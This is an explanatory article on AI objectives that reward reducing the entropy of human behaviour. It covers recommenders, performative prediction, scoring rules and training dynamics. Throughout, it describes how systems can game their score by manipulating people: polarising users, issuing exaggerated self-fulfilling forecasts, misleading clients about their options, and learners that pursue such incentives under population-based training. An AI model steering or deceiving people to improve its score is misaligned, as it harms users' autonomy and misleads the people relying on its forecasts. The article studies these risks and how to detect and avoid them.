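# Objectives that reward reducing the entropy of human behavior

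## What does it mean for an objective to reward predictable people?

Many AI systems learn from a score that measures how well they predict what people will click on, which answer people will approve of, or what people want. The score can rise because the system has learned more about people or because people have become easier to predict. An objective contains a *predictability reward* if some part of it scores higher when human behavior is less uncertain, whether or not the designer intended it.

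In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell presented this idea to a general audience, using social media as the example. Content-selection algorithms decide which posts or videos a user sees next, and their designers typically have them maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what appears. An algorithm can increase click-through by learning what the user likes and showing it. What it shows today can also affect what the user clicks on next month, so Russell says it can do better by shifting the user's preferences until their clicks are more predictable. It can then show items the user is very likely to click on, which increases revenue.

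Russell adds that a user's clicks are usually easier to forecast when the user's politics are extreme. He allows that there may be articles that committed centrists reliably click on, but finds it hard to imagine what they are. If he is right, a click-maximizing algorithm gets more reward by moving people toward the extremes, although nobody asked for that and the algorithm has no political goal. The user's mind is the part of its environment that it can alter to get more clicks. Russell blames this process for a resurgence of fascism and for damage to the foundations of democracy.

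Whether real recommenders do this is an empirical question. The narrower claim about the objective requires only that the system's output affects the user's later behavior and that this behavior affects the score. For Russell, the case illustrates a fault in what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and a machine optimizes it. The designers made clicks the objective and included nothing about leaving users' minds alone.

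He made the same case in his Reith Lectures, where, the New Statesman reported, he again spoke of making the user "more predictable". In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), a filmed interview, he instead said that the best strategy is to send people a chain of content that makes them more "susceptible" to clicking on whatever comes next. "Susceptible" does not mean quite the same thing as "predictable", and we need a measure of predictability to see how they differ.

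### Entropy and conditional entropy

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. Take a woman who orders either tea or coffee each time she visits a café. If she orders each half the time, her choice has 1 bit of entropy, the same as the toss of a fair coin, which is how TU Berlin's *Entropy and Its Operational Meaning* defines the unit. The general formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

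where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. The quantity −log₂ p is the surprise an outcome carries, and entropy is the average surprise. Suppose she now orders tea nine times in ten. A tea order carries only about 0.15 bits of surprise, and the rare coffee order carries about 3.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. At 99 to 1 the figure falls to 0.08, and if she always orders tea it is 0.

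*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who already has some information. For example, a customer might visit equally often in the morning and the afternoon, ordering tea on 90% of mornings, coffee on 90% of afternoons, and the other drink the rest of the time. To an observer who doesn't know the time, her order is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the time reduces that to 0.47 bits, even though her behavior hasn't changed.

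Entropy doesn't depend on *which* outcome is likely, so Russell's two words are not equivalent. A user who clicks on one item in ten is exactly as predictable as a user who clicks on nine in ten. A forecaster scored on accuracy does equally well with either, but a platform that depends on clicks for revenue does better with the user who clicks on nine.

But the platform also chooses what to show. Suppose it has one slot to fill for a user who wants football half the time and cooking the other half, and who clicks only on what she wants at that moment. Whichever it shows, it gets a click half the time. If her tastes shift to 90 to 10 in either direction, it can always show her favorite and get a click 90% of the time. The platform benefits from her having a reliable preference, whichever topic she prefers. Russell describes this situation in the book, where predictability is about which items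 people click on.

### Three ways to a better score

In the café example, an app that tries to guess the woman's order could go from 50% right to 90% right in at least three ways.

The app might model her better by starting to use the time of day, which its records already include. Her orders vary with it.

The app might put her in a situation that reveals more. Suppose she orders tea on 90% of days after a good night's sleep and coffee on 90% of days after a bad one. The app can't detect this pattern until it adds a question about her sleep.

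Or the app might change her. At first she really does pick at random, but the app lists tea at the top, discounts it and sends reminders about it. After a few months she orders tea nine times in ten out of habit, and would keep doing so even if she deleted the app.

| What the app did | Entropy of her order | Entropy given the app's information | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used its records better | 1 bit, unchanged | 0.47 bits, unchanged | 50% → 90% |
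| Asked a revealing question | 1 bit, unchanged | 1 → 0.47 bits | 50% → 90% |
| Changed her habits | 1 → 0.47 bits | 1 → 0.47 bits | 50% → 90% |

The score in the last column is the same in every row. Only the change of habits is the hazard at issue, because it is the only case in which the app gets its score by changing the person it is supposed to predict. That change may or may not be bad for her. Taking coffee off the menu would belong in the same row, because it would make her orders more regular without giving the app any information about her.

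Researchers who study *performative prediction*, meaning predictions that change the outcome they are about, have a formal version of this distinction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write that there are "two ways to be good at prediction", and call them learning and steering. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a new model, and D(φ) and D(θ) the data that people generate under each. The error of the new model once it is running is then

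Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right is the new model's error on people as the old model left them, and learning reduces it. The bracket is the change in error caused by people reacting to the new model, and steering reduces that. If the new model is wrong 30% of the time on existing data and 10% of the time after launch, steering accounts for the 20-point drop. The equation is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, but it shows that a system trained on results after launch is trained only on the total error. The split is also coarser than the café table, because a question about sleep would count as steering, just as a change of habits would, since it changes the data the app collects.

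Steering does not always make people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a video recommendation can fulfill itself, because a prominent video gets more clicks, while a traffic forecast can defeat itself, because drivers crowd onto the road it predicted would be clear. The two effects can also occur together. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model's success with one group carries over to other people when its predictions influence both. In the worst case, the people in the sample, such as an app's existing users, fulfill the predictions while the wider population negates them, so the model's excellent score on existing users is a poor guide to how it will do with anyone else. The paper also proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

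Designers who reward surprise to make an agent explore face the reverse problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can either carry out an inspection or keep a randomly changing display running. An agent rewarded for surprise keeps the display running because the random changes continue to produce reward, even though it already knows the display is random and learns nothing about the world from watching it. Similarly, an agent rewarded for certainty can earn reward by removing variation without understanding it.

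Distinguishing the rows of the table therefore requires a causal account of what the system can affect, as well as the score. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a criterion. A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a causal path runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to its score. In the paper's example, a lecturer who wants good test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to control attendance. Illness among students also affects results, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it. By this criterion, a weather forecaster has no incentive to make the weather simpler, but a feed that shapes its readers' habits, and scores better when those habits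 are regular, may have an incentive to make them more regular.

### Three families of objective

An *objective* is the number that training pushes up or down. In supervised learning, developers give a system labeled examples, and training lowers its *loss*, a number that grows with its errors. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, receives rewards, and learns to favor actions that lead to more reward over time.

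The simplest way to score a system on people's behavior is with a prediction loss. In the running example of *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), a video platform forecasts how long each viewer will watch a channel, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual watch time. If the platform forecasts ten minutes and the viewer watches four, the loss is 36. The platform then uses the forecasts to rank videos. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) reports that some platforms optimize for predicted engagement, such as clicks and likes. Hardt and colleagues point out that a platform can raise its profit by predicting better or by steering people toward behavior that is "easier to predict and monetize". They add that a platform could reward video creators for consistency, so that the popularity of each new video becomes easier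 to forecast.

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text, most of it written by people. Developers then commonly apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to forecast this approval, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode with the writer Brian Christian describes a simple example of learning from comparisons, in which people taught a robot to do backflips in about an hour just by saying which of two attempts looked more like one. Unlike the robot, which doesn't change what people think a backflip is, a chatbot that talks with its judges every day might change what they think a good answer is. Approval that follows a simple rule is easier for the reward model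 to forecast than approval that depends on the judge, the question and the day.

In preference inference, the third family, the system tries to work out what a person wants and then acts on it. If someone pays extra for an aisle seat three times, a travel assistant infers that she likes aisle seats and books the next one without asking. The formal model is the *assistance game*, which *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function. The human knows the function, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it as the two interact. Russell offers the approach as his remedy for the standard model, because a machine that is unsure what people want has reason to ask and to accept correction. Yet he concedes that preferences are plastic, and that a machine might gradually mold them "in directions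 that make them easier to satisfy". Preferences that are easy to satisfy need not be easy to predict, but in both cases the machine can do better by changing the person.

### Predictability and manipulation

Rewarding predictability partly overlaps with manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent (in the thin sense that it can be understood as planning how its behavior serves an objective), whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The paper treats predictability as an example of an incentive rather than as a separate axis, noting that recommender systems could gain engagement by making their users' behavior more predictable.

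Manipulating someone doesn't necessarily make them more predictable. Suppose the café app invents a health scare about tea, and the woman who ordered tea nine times in ten now orders coffee nine times in ten. The app has deceived her and reversed her habit, but the entropy of her order is still 0.47 bits. If the scare instead leaves her equally likely to order either drink, the entropy rises to 1 bit.

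The reverse happens too. Suppose the app proposes a standing order for tea, explains that regular orders help the café plan, and offers a discount in return. She thinks it over and agrees. Her entropy drops to nearly zero and the app's forecasts become almost perfect, though the app has hidden nothing from her. Checking for covert influence would not flag the standing order, just as checking for falling entropy would miss the health scare.

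## Why do accurate forecasts score better when people are predictable?

After the woman in the café agreed to a standing order, the app's forecasts became almost perfect because her orders hardly varied. The standard ways of scoring forecasts all give better scores when people's behavior varies less. For the most common one, the loss can be split algebraically into a part that comes from the forecaster's errors and a part that comes from the variety in what people do.

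### The two parts of log loss

Suppose the app forecasts a 70% chance of tea. Under *log loss*, its loss is the surprise of her order, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that order. The loss is −log₂ 0.7, or 0.515 bits, if she orders tea and 1.737 bits if she orders coffee. If she orders tea 90% of the time, the app's average loss is 0.9 × 0.515 + 0.1 × 1.737, or about 0.64 bits. Developers train language models on the same loss, with the next word in place of the drink.

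Write q for the true probability of each outcome and p for the forecast. Then

expected loss = −Σ q log₂ p = −Σ q log₂ q + Σ q log₂ (q/p)

The first term on the right is the entropy of her behavior, 0.47 bits. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the forecast is from the truth. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.17 bits.

If the app can't affect her order, it can shrink only the gap, and it does best by announcing 90%. Log loss is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an honest forecast does best as long as it can't affect the outcome. If the app can affect her order, it can also shrink the entropy.

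If the app sees some context, such as the time of day, the first term becomes the conditional entropy of her order given that context. If the app makes better use of its records, it reduces only the gap.

The classical theory of scoring rules did not account for influence on the event being forecast. In 1956, John McCarthy first stated clearly what makes a scoring rule proper. He explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

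Even when forecasters don't influence what they predict, their scores depend partly on how predictable it is. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that comparing scores from different places or seasons can confuse the forecaster's performance with the predictability of the weather. A forecaster in a steady climate can score better than a more skillful one in a changeable climate.

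### Forecasts that make themselves true

Now suppose the app shows the woman its forecast before she orders, and she is suggestible. She orders tea 60% of the time if the app forecasts a 60% chance of tea, and 95% of the time if it forecasts 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so the gap is zero and the loss is just the entropy, which is 0.97 bits for the 60% forecast and 0.29 bits for the 95% forecast. An app that minimizes its loss will therefore show her the 95% forecast, without telling her anything false.

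*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a *fixed point* if it equals what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. If f(p) is the true probability after someone announces p, a fixed point satisfies f(p) = p. The idea comes from an old argument about whether anyone can publicly predict social events. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani answered sceptics by proving that a correct public prediction exists when people's reaction varies continuously with the forecast, and Simon proved this separately the same year.

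Accurate forecasts can be impossible when people's reaction changes suddenly once a forecast crosses some threshold. In a stylized example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Every forecast is then wrong, because distancing prevents the cases when the forecast is above one half, and they occur otherwise.

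Often there are several fixed points instead. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system for her startup's chance of success, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. Their expected log losses are 0.47, 0.72 and 0.47 bits, so minimizing log loss rules out 80% but doesn't settle whether to answer 10% or 90%. Heitzig objects that choosing any of the three means deciding how likely the startup is to succeed, on grounds the founder didn't give in her question.

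### When a wrong forecast beats an accurate one

The app does not have to be accurate. Suppose the woman orders tea half the time when left alone, and a forecast moves her chance of ordering it most of the way toward the forecast probability. If the app announces a probability q that she will order tea, her true chance becomes 0.5 + 0.8(q − 0.5). The forecast matches her true chance only when q is 50%.

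| Announced chance of tea | True chance | Entropy (bits) | Gap (bits) | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 96% | 87% | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

The accurate forecast of 50% has the worst loss in the table. Announcing 90% overstates her chance of ordering tea by eight points, but the loss is only 0.72 bits because the announcement makes her much more predictable. The best forecast is about 96%. Above that, the penalty for the rare coffee order grows faster than the entropy falls. A forecast of 4% would do just as well as 96%, but she would usually order coffee.

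A small exaggeration nearly always improves the score, even when the forecast has a weaker influence. Suppose the fixed point is 70% and her true chance moves half a point for every point in the forecast. If the app announces 71%, the true chance rises to 70.5%. Her entropy falls by about 0.006 bits, while the half-point error adds only about 0.0001 bits to the gap, because the gap grows with the square of the error. The exception is a fixed point at 50%, where entropy is at its peak and a small change in her chance barely lowers it. In that case, the accurate forecast scores best if her chance moves by at most half a point per point of forecast. In the table it moves by 0.8 points.

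### Other scoring rules

Every proper scoring rule splits in the same way. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule's entropy as the expected loss of an honest forecast, and its divergence as whatever a wrong forecast adds. Log loss gives the entropy and KL divergence above. The *Brier score*, which meteorologists introduced in 1950, charges the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Its expected value is

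q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

for a true chance q and a forecast p. An honest forecast costs 0.25 when the true chance is 50%, 0.24 at 60% and about 0.05 at 95%.

Gneiting and Raftery, who treat higher scores as better, show that a scoring rule is proper exactly when an honest forecast's expected score is a convex function of the true distribution and the expected score of any fixed forecast is a tangent to that function at that forecast. A convex function curves upward like a bowl, so an honest forecast's expected score is highest when one outcome is certain.

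The café example shows why the graph must sag. Suppose the woman orders tea 90% of the time on half of all days and 10% of the time on the other half. A forecaster who can tell the days apart could still announce 50% every day. Because the rule is proper, honest forecasts of 90% and 10% must score at least as well on average. The average of the honest scores at 90% and 10% is therefore at least the honest score at 50%, and the same argument works for any mixture.

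For lower entropy to always score better, the rule must be *symmetric* in addition to the convexity condition. Symmetric means that an honest forecast of 90% tea scores the same as an honest forecast of 90% coffee. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022) proves that with two outcomes and a symmetric rule, the fixed point with lower entropy always scores higher. Log loss and the Brier score are both symmetric.

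They also show that for either outcome there is a strictly proper rule that rewards making that outcome more likely. In their example, an honest forecast of p scores p² on average. It scores 0.25 if tea has a 50% chance and only 0.0025 if tea has a 5% chance, although the woman is far more predictable in the second case. This rule is the Brier score, turned into a reward, plus a bonus of 1 whenever she orders tea. A forecaster without influence can't affect the bonus, so it still forecasts honestly. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore class rules that differ only by such a bonus as equivalent. For a forecaster with influence, the two rules are very different, because the Brier score rewards making her more predictable, while adding the bonus rewards getting her to order tea. A platform that values both good forecasts and clicks has a bonus of this kind in its objective.

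With three or more outcomes, symmetric scoring rules can rank people's predictability differently. For example, one customer might split her orders evenly between tea and coffee, while another orders tea 70% of the time and coffee and juice 15% each. Accurate forecasts have a lower expected log loss for the first customer (1.00 bits against 1.18), but a lower expected Brier score, summed over the three drinks, for the second (0.465 against 0.50).

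### How far from honest?

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied two ways a forecast can change the chance of a yes-or-no event. Under *drift*, the chance moves toward the forecast, from p to α times the forecast plus (1 − α) times p, where α is the strength of the influence. Under *reversion*, an extreme forecast pushes the chance back toward 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. Chan proved that under either model, and for every strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster can get a better expected score by reporting something other than the original chance p, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

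For drift and the Brier score, Chan derived the best forecast exactly:

best forecast = p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α + k)

k is the weight of an audit penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the original chance. The formula holds when the denominator is positive, and forecasts can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the original chance is 80% and the influence is 0.25. Without audits (k = 0), the best forecast is 95%, which raises the true chance only to about 84%. With k = 2, the best forecast is 85%. A larger k brings it closer to 80%, but no finite k makes it exactly 80%. The audit also requires someone to know how far the forecast was from the original chance, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true one.

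In the reversion case, publishing the original chance changes it. If a candidate has an 80% chance of winning before any forecast is published, announcing 80% lowers it to about 69%. The accurate public forecast is about 73%. But the best forecast under the Brier score is about 68%, because it keeps supporters voting and leaves the candidate with a 76% chance. The forecaster therefore makes forecasts more extreme than is accurate when they are self-fulfilling and less extreme when they are self-defeating, and in both cases the outcome becomes more certain than it would be under an accurate forecast.

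Oesterheld and colleagues allow almost any smooth reaction to the forecast. They prove that if the reaction is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both the best-scoring forecast and a fixed point (a forecast that is accurate after people react to it).

Let L be the most the true probability can change per unit change in the forecast. With two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most L/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22 L under log loss. If L = 0.25, those limits are 12.5 and about 5.5 percentage points. The limit is lower under log loss partly because log loss heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is often 0% or 100%, even when the outcome is uncertain.

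For two outcomes, a designer who knows L can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but such rules penalize misreports very unevenly. To keep the error within one point when L is 0.5, the rule that Treutlein and colleagues construct penalizes a given misreport about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and they prove that every rule with such a guarantee is similarly lopsided. Under these rules, the forecaster is nearly honest but still favors whichever fixed point scores best.

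For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule gives such a guarantee. Picture the possible forecasts for tea, coffee and juice as points on a triangular map, where the height at each point is the expected score of an honest forecast. If the forecast is at one point and the true probabilities are at another, the expected score is the height, above the true point, of the plane tangent to the surface at the forecast. That plane is level along the contour line, so an error in that direction barely lowers the score. Suppose people respond to a sideways shift in the forecast by changing their behavior so that the true probabilities move uphill. The forecaster can then misreport sideways, lose hardly any score from the error, and score higher overall because of the uphill move. This construction needs at least three outcomes, because with two the map is a line and has no sideways direction. Oesterheld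 and colleagues show that it works against any proper scoring rule, and that the unavoidable error shrinks no faster than L does when influence is weak.

They simulated 1,000 random linear reactions over five outcomes, scored the forecasts with the Brier score, and dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives about that distance. The middle half of the runs fell between 0.04 and 0.14. The error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the fixed point was (0.41) than with the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31). The simulated worlds are highly simplified, and the forecaster knows exactly how people will react, so the results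 show what the objective rewards under those conditions and don't estimate the errors of any deployed system.

### Influence, and the choice of outcome

The effects described so far depend on forecasts influencing what people do. If nobody sees a forecast and nothing acts on it, the entropy term is constant and the honest forecast has the best expected score. A very small influence causes only a very small distortion. In Chan's drift model with α = 0.01 and no audits, for example, the best forecast for an 80% chance is 80.3%. Treutlein and colleagues caution that influence may compound when a system makes many predictions. Whether training leads a system to use its influence at all is a separate question.

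Besides suggestion, a forecaster can influence people by misleading them about their options. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a client asks a forecaster about two actions and takes the one it rates more likely to succeed. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the client picks the first and the forecaster loses 1 bit on average. If the forecaster claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the client picks the second and the average loss falls to 0.81 bits. The forecast for the second action is accurate, and nobody tests the lie because the client never takes the first.

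The client gets the worse option only because it is more predictable. If the second action had succeeded 75% of the time, the forecaster and the client would have favored the same action, because an accurate forecast has the same expected log loss at 75% as at 25%.

An example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows that this indifference can have serious consequences. A newspaper's AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula for the readers' reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Log loss doesn't count the damage done by a bank run, so the 10% and 90% forecasts are equally good, each with an expected loss of 0.47 bits. If the system may also publish inaccurate forecasts, the best low forecast is between 5% and 6%, with an expected loss of 0.43 bits. The best overall is about 97%,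 which makes the true chance of a run 94% and has an expected loss of 0.36 bits. The high forecast scores better because readers react more strongly to a change in the forecast near 90% than near 10%, so exaggerating there makes the outcome more certain.

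## When does training make a system act on this reward?

Whether a system acts on a predictability reward depends on how its developers train it as well as how they score it. The newspaper's AI system would score best by announcing a 97% chance of a bank run, but it would not necessarily learn to do so. If its developers train it only on records of past bank runs, it never sees readers react to its forecasts.

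*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for describing when a system acts on an incentive. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behavior. *Auto-induced distributional shift* occurs when a system's outputs change its input data, such as its users' behavior. This change can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it warns about.

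A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. This would raise its accuracy without changing anyone's habits, because the users who stay are easier to predict on average. Training reveals this incentive only if it connects what the recommender shows with who comes back. Even then, the recommender might not act on it, perhaps because it is hard to learn which articles put people off.

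Machine learning already relies on hiding incentives. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorized the answers, so developers keep the test data out of training. But hiding an incentive doesn't prevent the behavior, so a recommender may still change its users by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to change users over giving the system an incentive to keep them as they are, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

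### Checking whether the incentive is present

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to find out which incentives a system could have. A diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its score, and the other variables that matter. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into the decision shows what the system knows when it decides.

In the paper's recommender example, the system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions. The system is scored on clicks, which depend on both the posts and the later opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but not to use polarizing posts to make the user click more predictably.

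Everitt and colleagues define an incentive to influence opinions with a thought experiment. The system shows the post that the best policy would show, but the user has the opinions they would have formed after seeing some other post. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinions. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a causal path from the decision through the variable to the score, which is the rule from the lecturer example.

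The user's later opinions lie on such a path. The system would also benefit from changing the user's original opinions, but they don't lie on such a path because it can't change the past. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions. They propose scoring the recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not affect the score. This works only if the separate model predicts the clicks of the original user, not of someone earlier posts have already influenced.

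A path in the diagram shows only that the incentive is possible. The diagram contains no numbers, so it can't show how strong an incentive is or whether another outweighs it. Whoever draws the diagram also has to know where the arrows go, and causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in this form.

### Retraining, and optimizing through people's reactions

Most prediction models learn by *gradient descent*. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each number inside the model changed slightly, then adjusts those numbers to lower the loss. On a fixed dataset, this calculation holds people's behavior constant. If the café's records show that the woman ordered tea on 60% of mornings, a forecast of 75% only raises the loss on those records. The incentive to change her habits may exist once the app is running, but the training calculation doesn't include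 it.

Developers often retrain their models on newer data, which includes people's reactions to the previous model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this process. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that its deployment produces gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss, when each model's loss is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

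Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the café case works the same way. Suppose the woman orders tea on 60% of mornings when the app forecasts 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises her true chance of ordering tea by 0.3 percentage points. The app's loss is the Brier score.

| How the developers train the app | Forecast of tea | True chance | Expected loss |
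|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on records from before launch | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Repeatedly, on the newest records | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| By optimizing through her reaction | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

After launch, the developers find that she orders tea on 63% of mornings, so they retrain the app to forecast 63%. Her true chance rises to 63.9%, and further rounds bring the forecast and her behavior together at 64.3%. In general, if μ is how far her chance is above 50% when the forecast is 50%, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence, then

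stable forecast = 50% + μ / (1 − ε)

optimal forecast = 50% + μ / (1 − 2ε)

With μ at 10 points and ε at 0.3, the stable forecast is 64.3% and the optimal forecast is 75%. The stable forecast is the fixed point from the theory of scoring rules, and the optimal forecast is the exaggeration that scores best. Retraining stops at the stable forecast because each step only fits the forecast to the latest records. Training can reach 75% only if it accounts for how a higher forecast would change the records.

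Retraining still made the woman more predictable, moving her from 60% to 64.3%, but this was a side effect and stopped once the forecast was accurate. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) finds a similar benefit in a mathematical model of prediction with many variables. When a model's influence reinforces existing trends, its error at the stable point can be lower than without any influence, if the developers choose the best *regularization*, a penalty that keeps the model simple.

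Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and people react weakly enough. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1. They also show that, for sufficiently curved losses, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to how strongly people react. If a system has little influence, it therefore matters little whether training finds a stable model or an optimal one.

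When forecasts strongly influence behavior, retraining can stop at a forecast far from the one with the lowest loss. If the woman is so suggestible that every forecast comes true, retraining does not change a forecast of 50%, even though that forecast has the highest loss and a forecast of 100% would have none. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that the same thing can happen with much richer forecasts. A forecaster can pass every test of whether its forecasts match the outcomes while explaining none of the variation in what people do.

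Perdomo also shows that standard methods for keeping forecasts calibrated as data arrives lead to stability, however abruptly people react. He criticizes such forecasters for missing the better scores available from steering. But the result is reassuring for anyone worried about steering, because it means that common ways of keeping forecasts accurate don't use steering to improve their scores.

That reassurance depends on how developers train and what data they have. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that learn outcomes only for people they accept, as a bank sees repayments only from applicants it lends to. It shows that retraining on this partial record can undermine the guarantee of reaching a stable model. Meanwhile, optimizing through people's reactions is becoming more practical. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative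 Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) introduces a method, Performative Trust-Region Optimization, that doesn't require a theory of how people respond. Developers deploy slightly different versions of a model, measure how the population's response affects the loss, and use the differences to choose the next version. In the café, this would mean trying a forecast of 66%, seeing her order more tea, and moving further above 64.3%.

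Language models can also be trained repeatedly on data that earlier versions helped create. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studies models trained on model-generated text and finds that quality and diversity decline in ways that depend on the human text in the mix. A political lean can grow, shrink or reverse. These experiments measure changes in the text, so they don't show whether such a loop would make a model's users more predictable.

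### How selection can reveal the incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests of whether a training method reveals an incentive to change the data. In each test, a learner can improve its score in the intended way or by making its future tasks easier.

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two numbers that vary at random around zero. Predicting zero for both is best if the learner can't affect them. But if its prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number is exactly zero on the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error. If the other number has a variance of 1, holding it at zero lowers the expected squared error by 1. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts above 0.5 to get this reduction.

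Learners trained by plain gradient descent passed the test, because each adjustment lowered the error on the current round, and predicting zero minimized that error. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies their training settings. If a learner's prediction drifted above 0.5, its other target became easy to predict, so its score improved and the program copied it. Many learners then failed the test, although the loss function had not changed. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

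The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperating means giving up reward now to get an easier situation later, as a recommender would if it used today's recommendations to make tomorrow's user more predictable.

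Again, the plain learners passed, and population-based training made many fail, even when it compared the learners after every round. That seems too soon for an agent to benefit from having cooperated. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous round, so it tends to receive the higher rewards in the table's bottom row. Selection therefore favors cooperators even when it uses only the current round's rewards.

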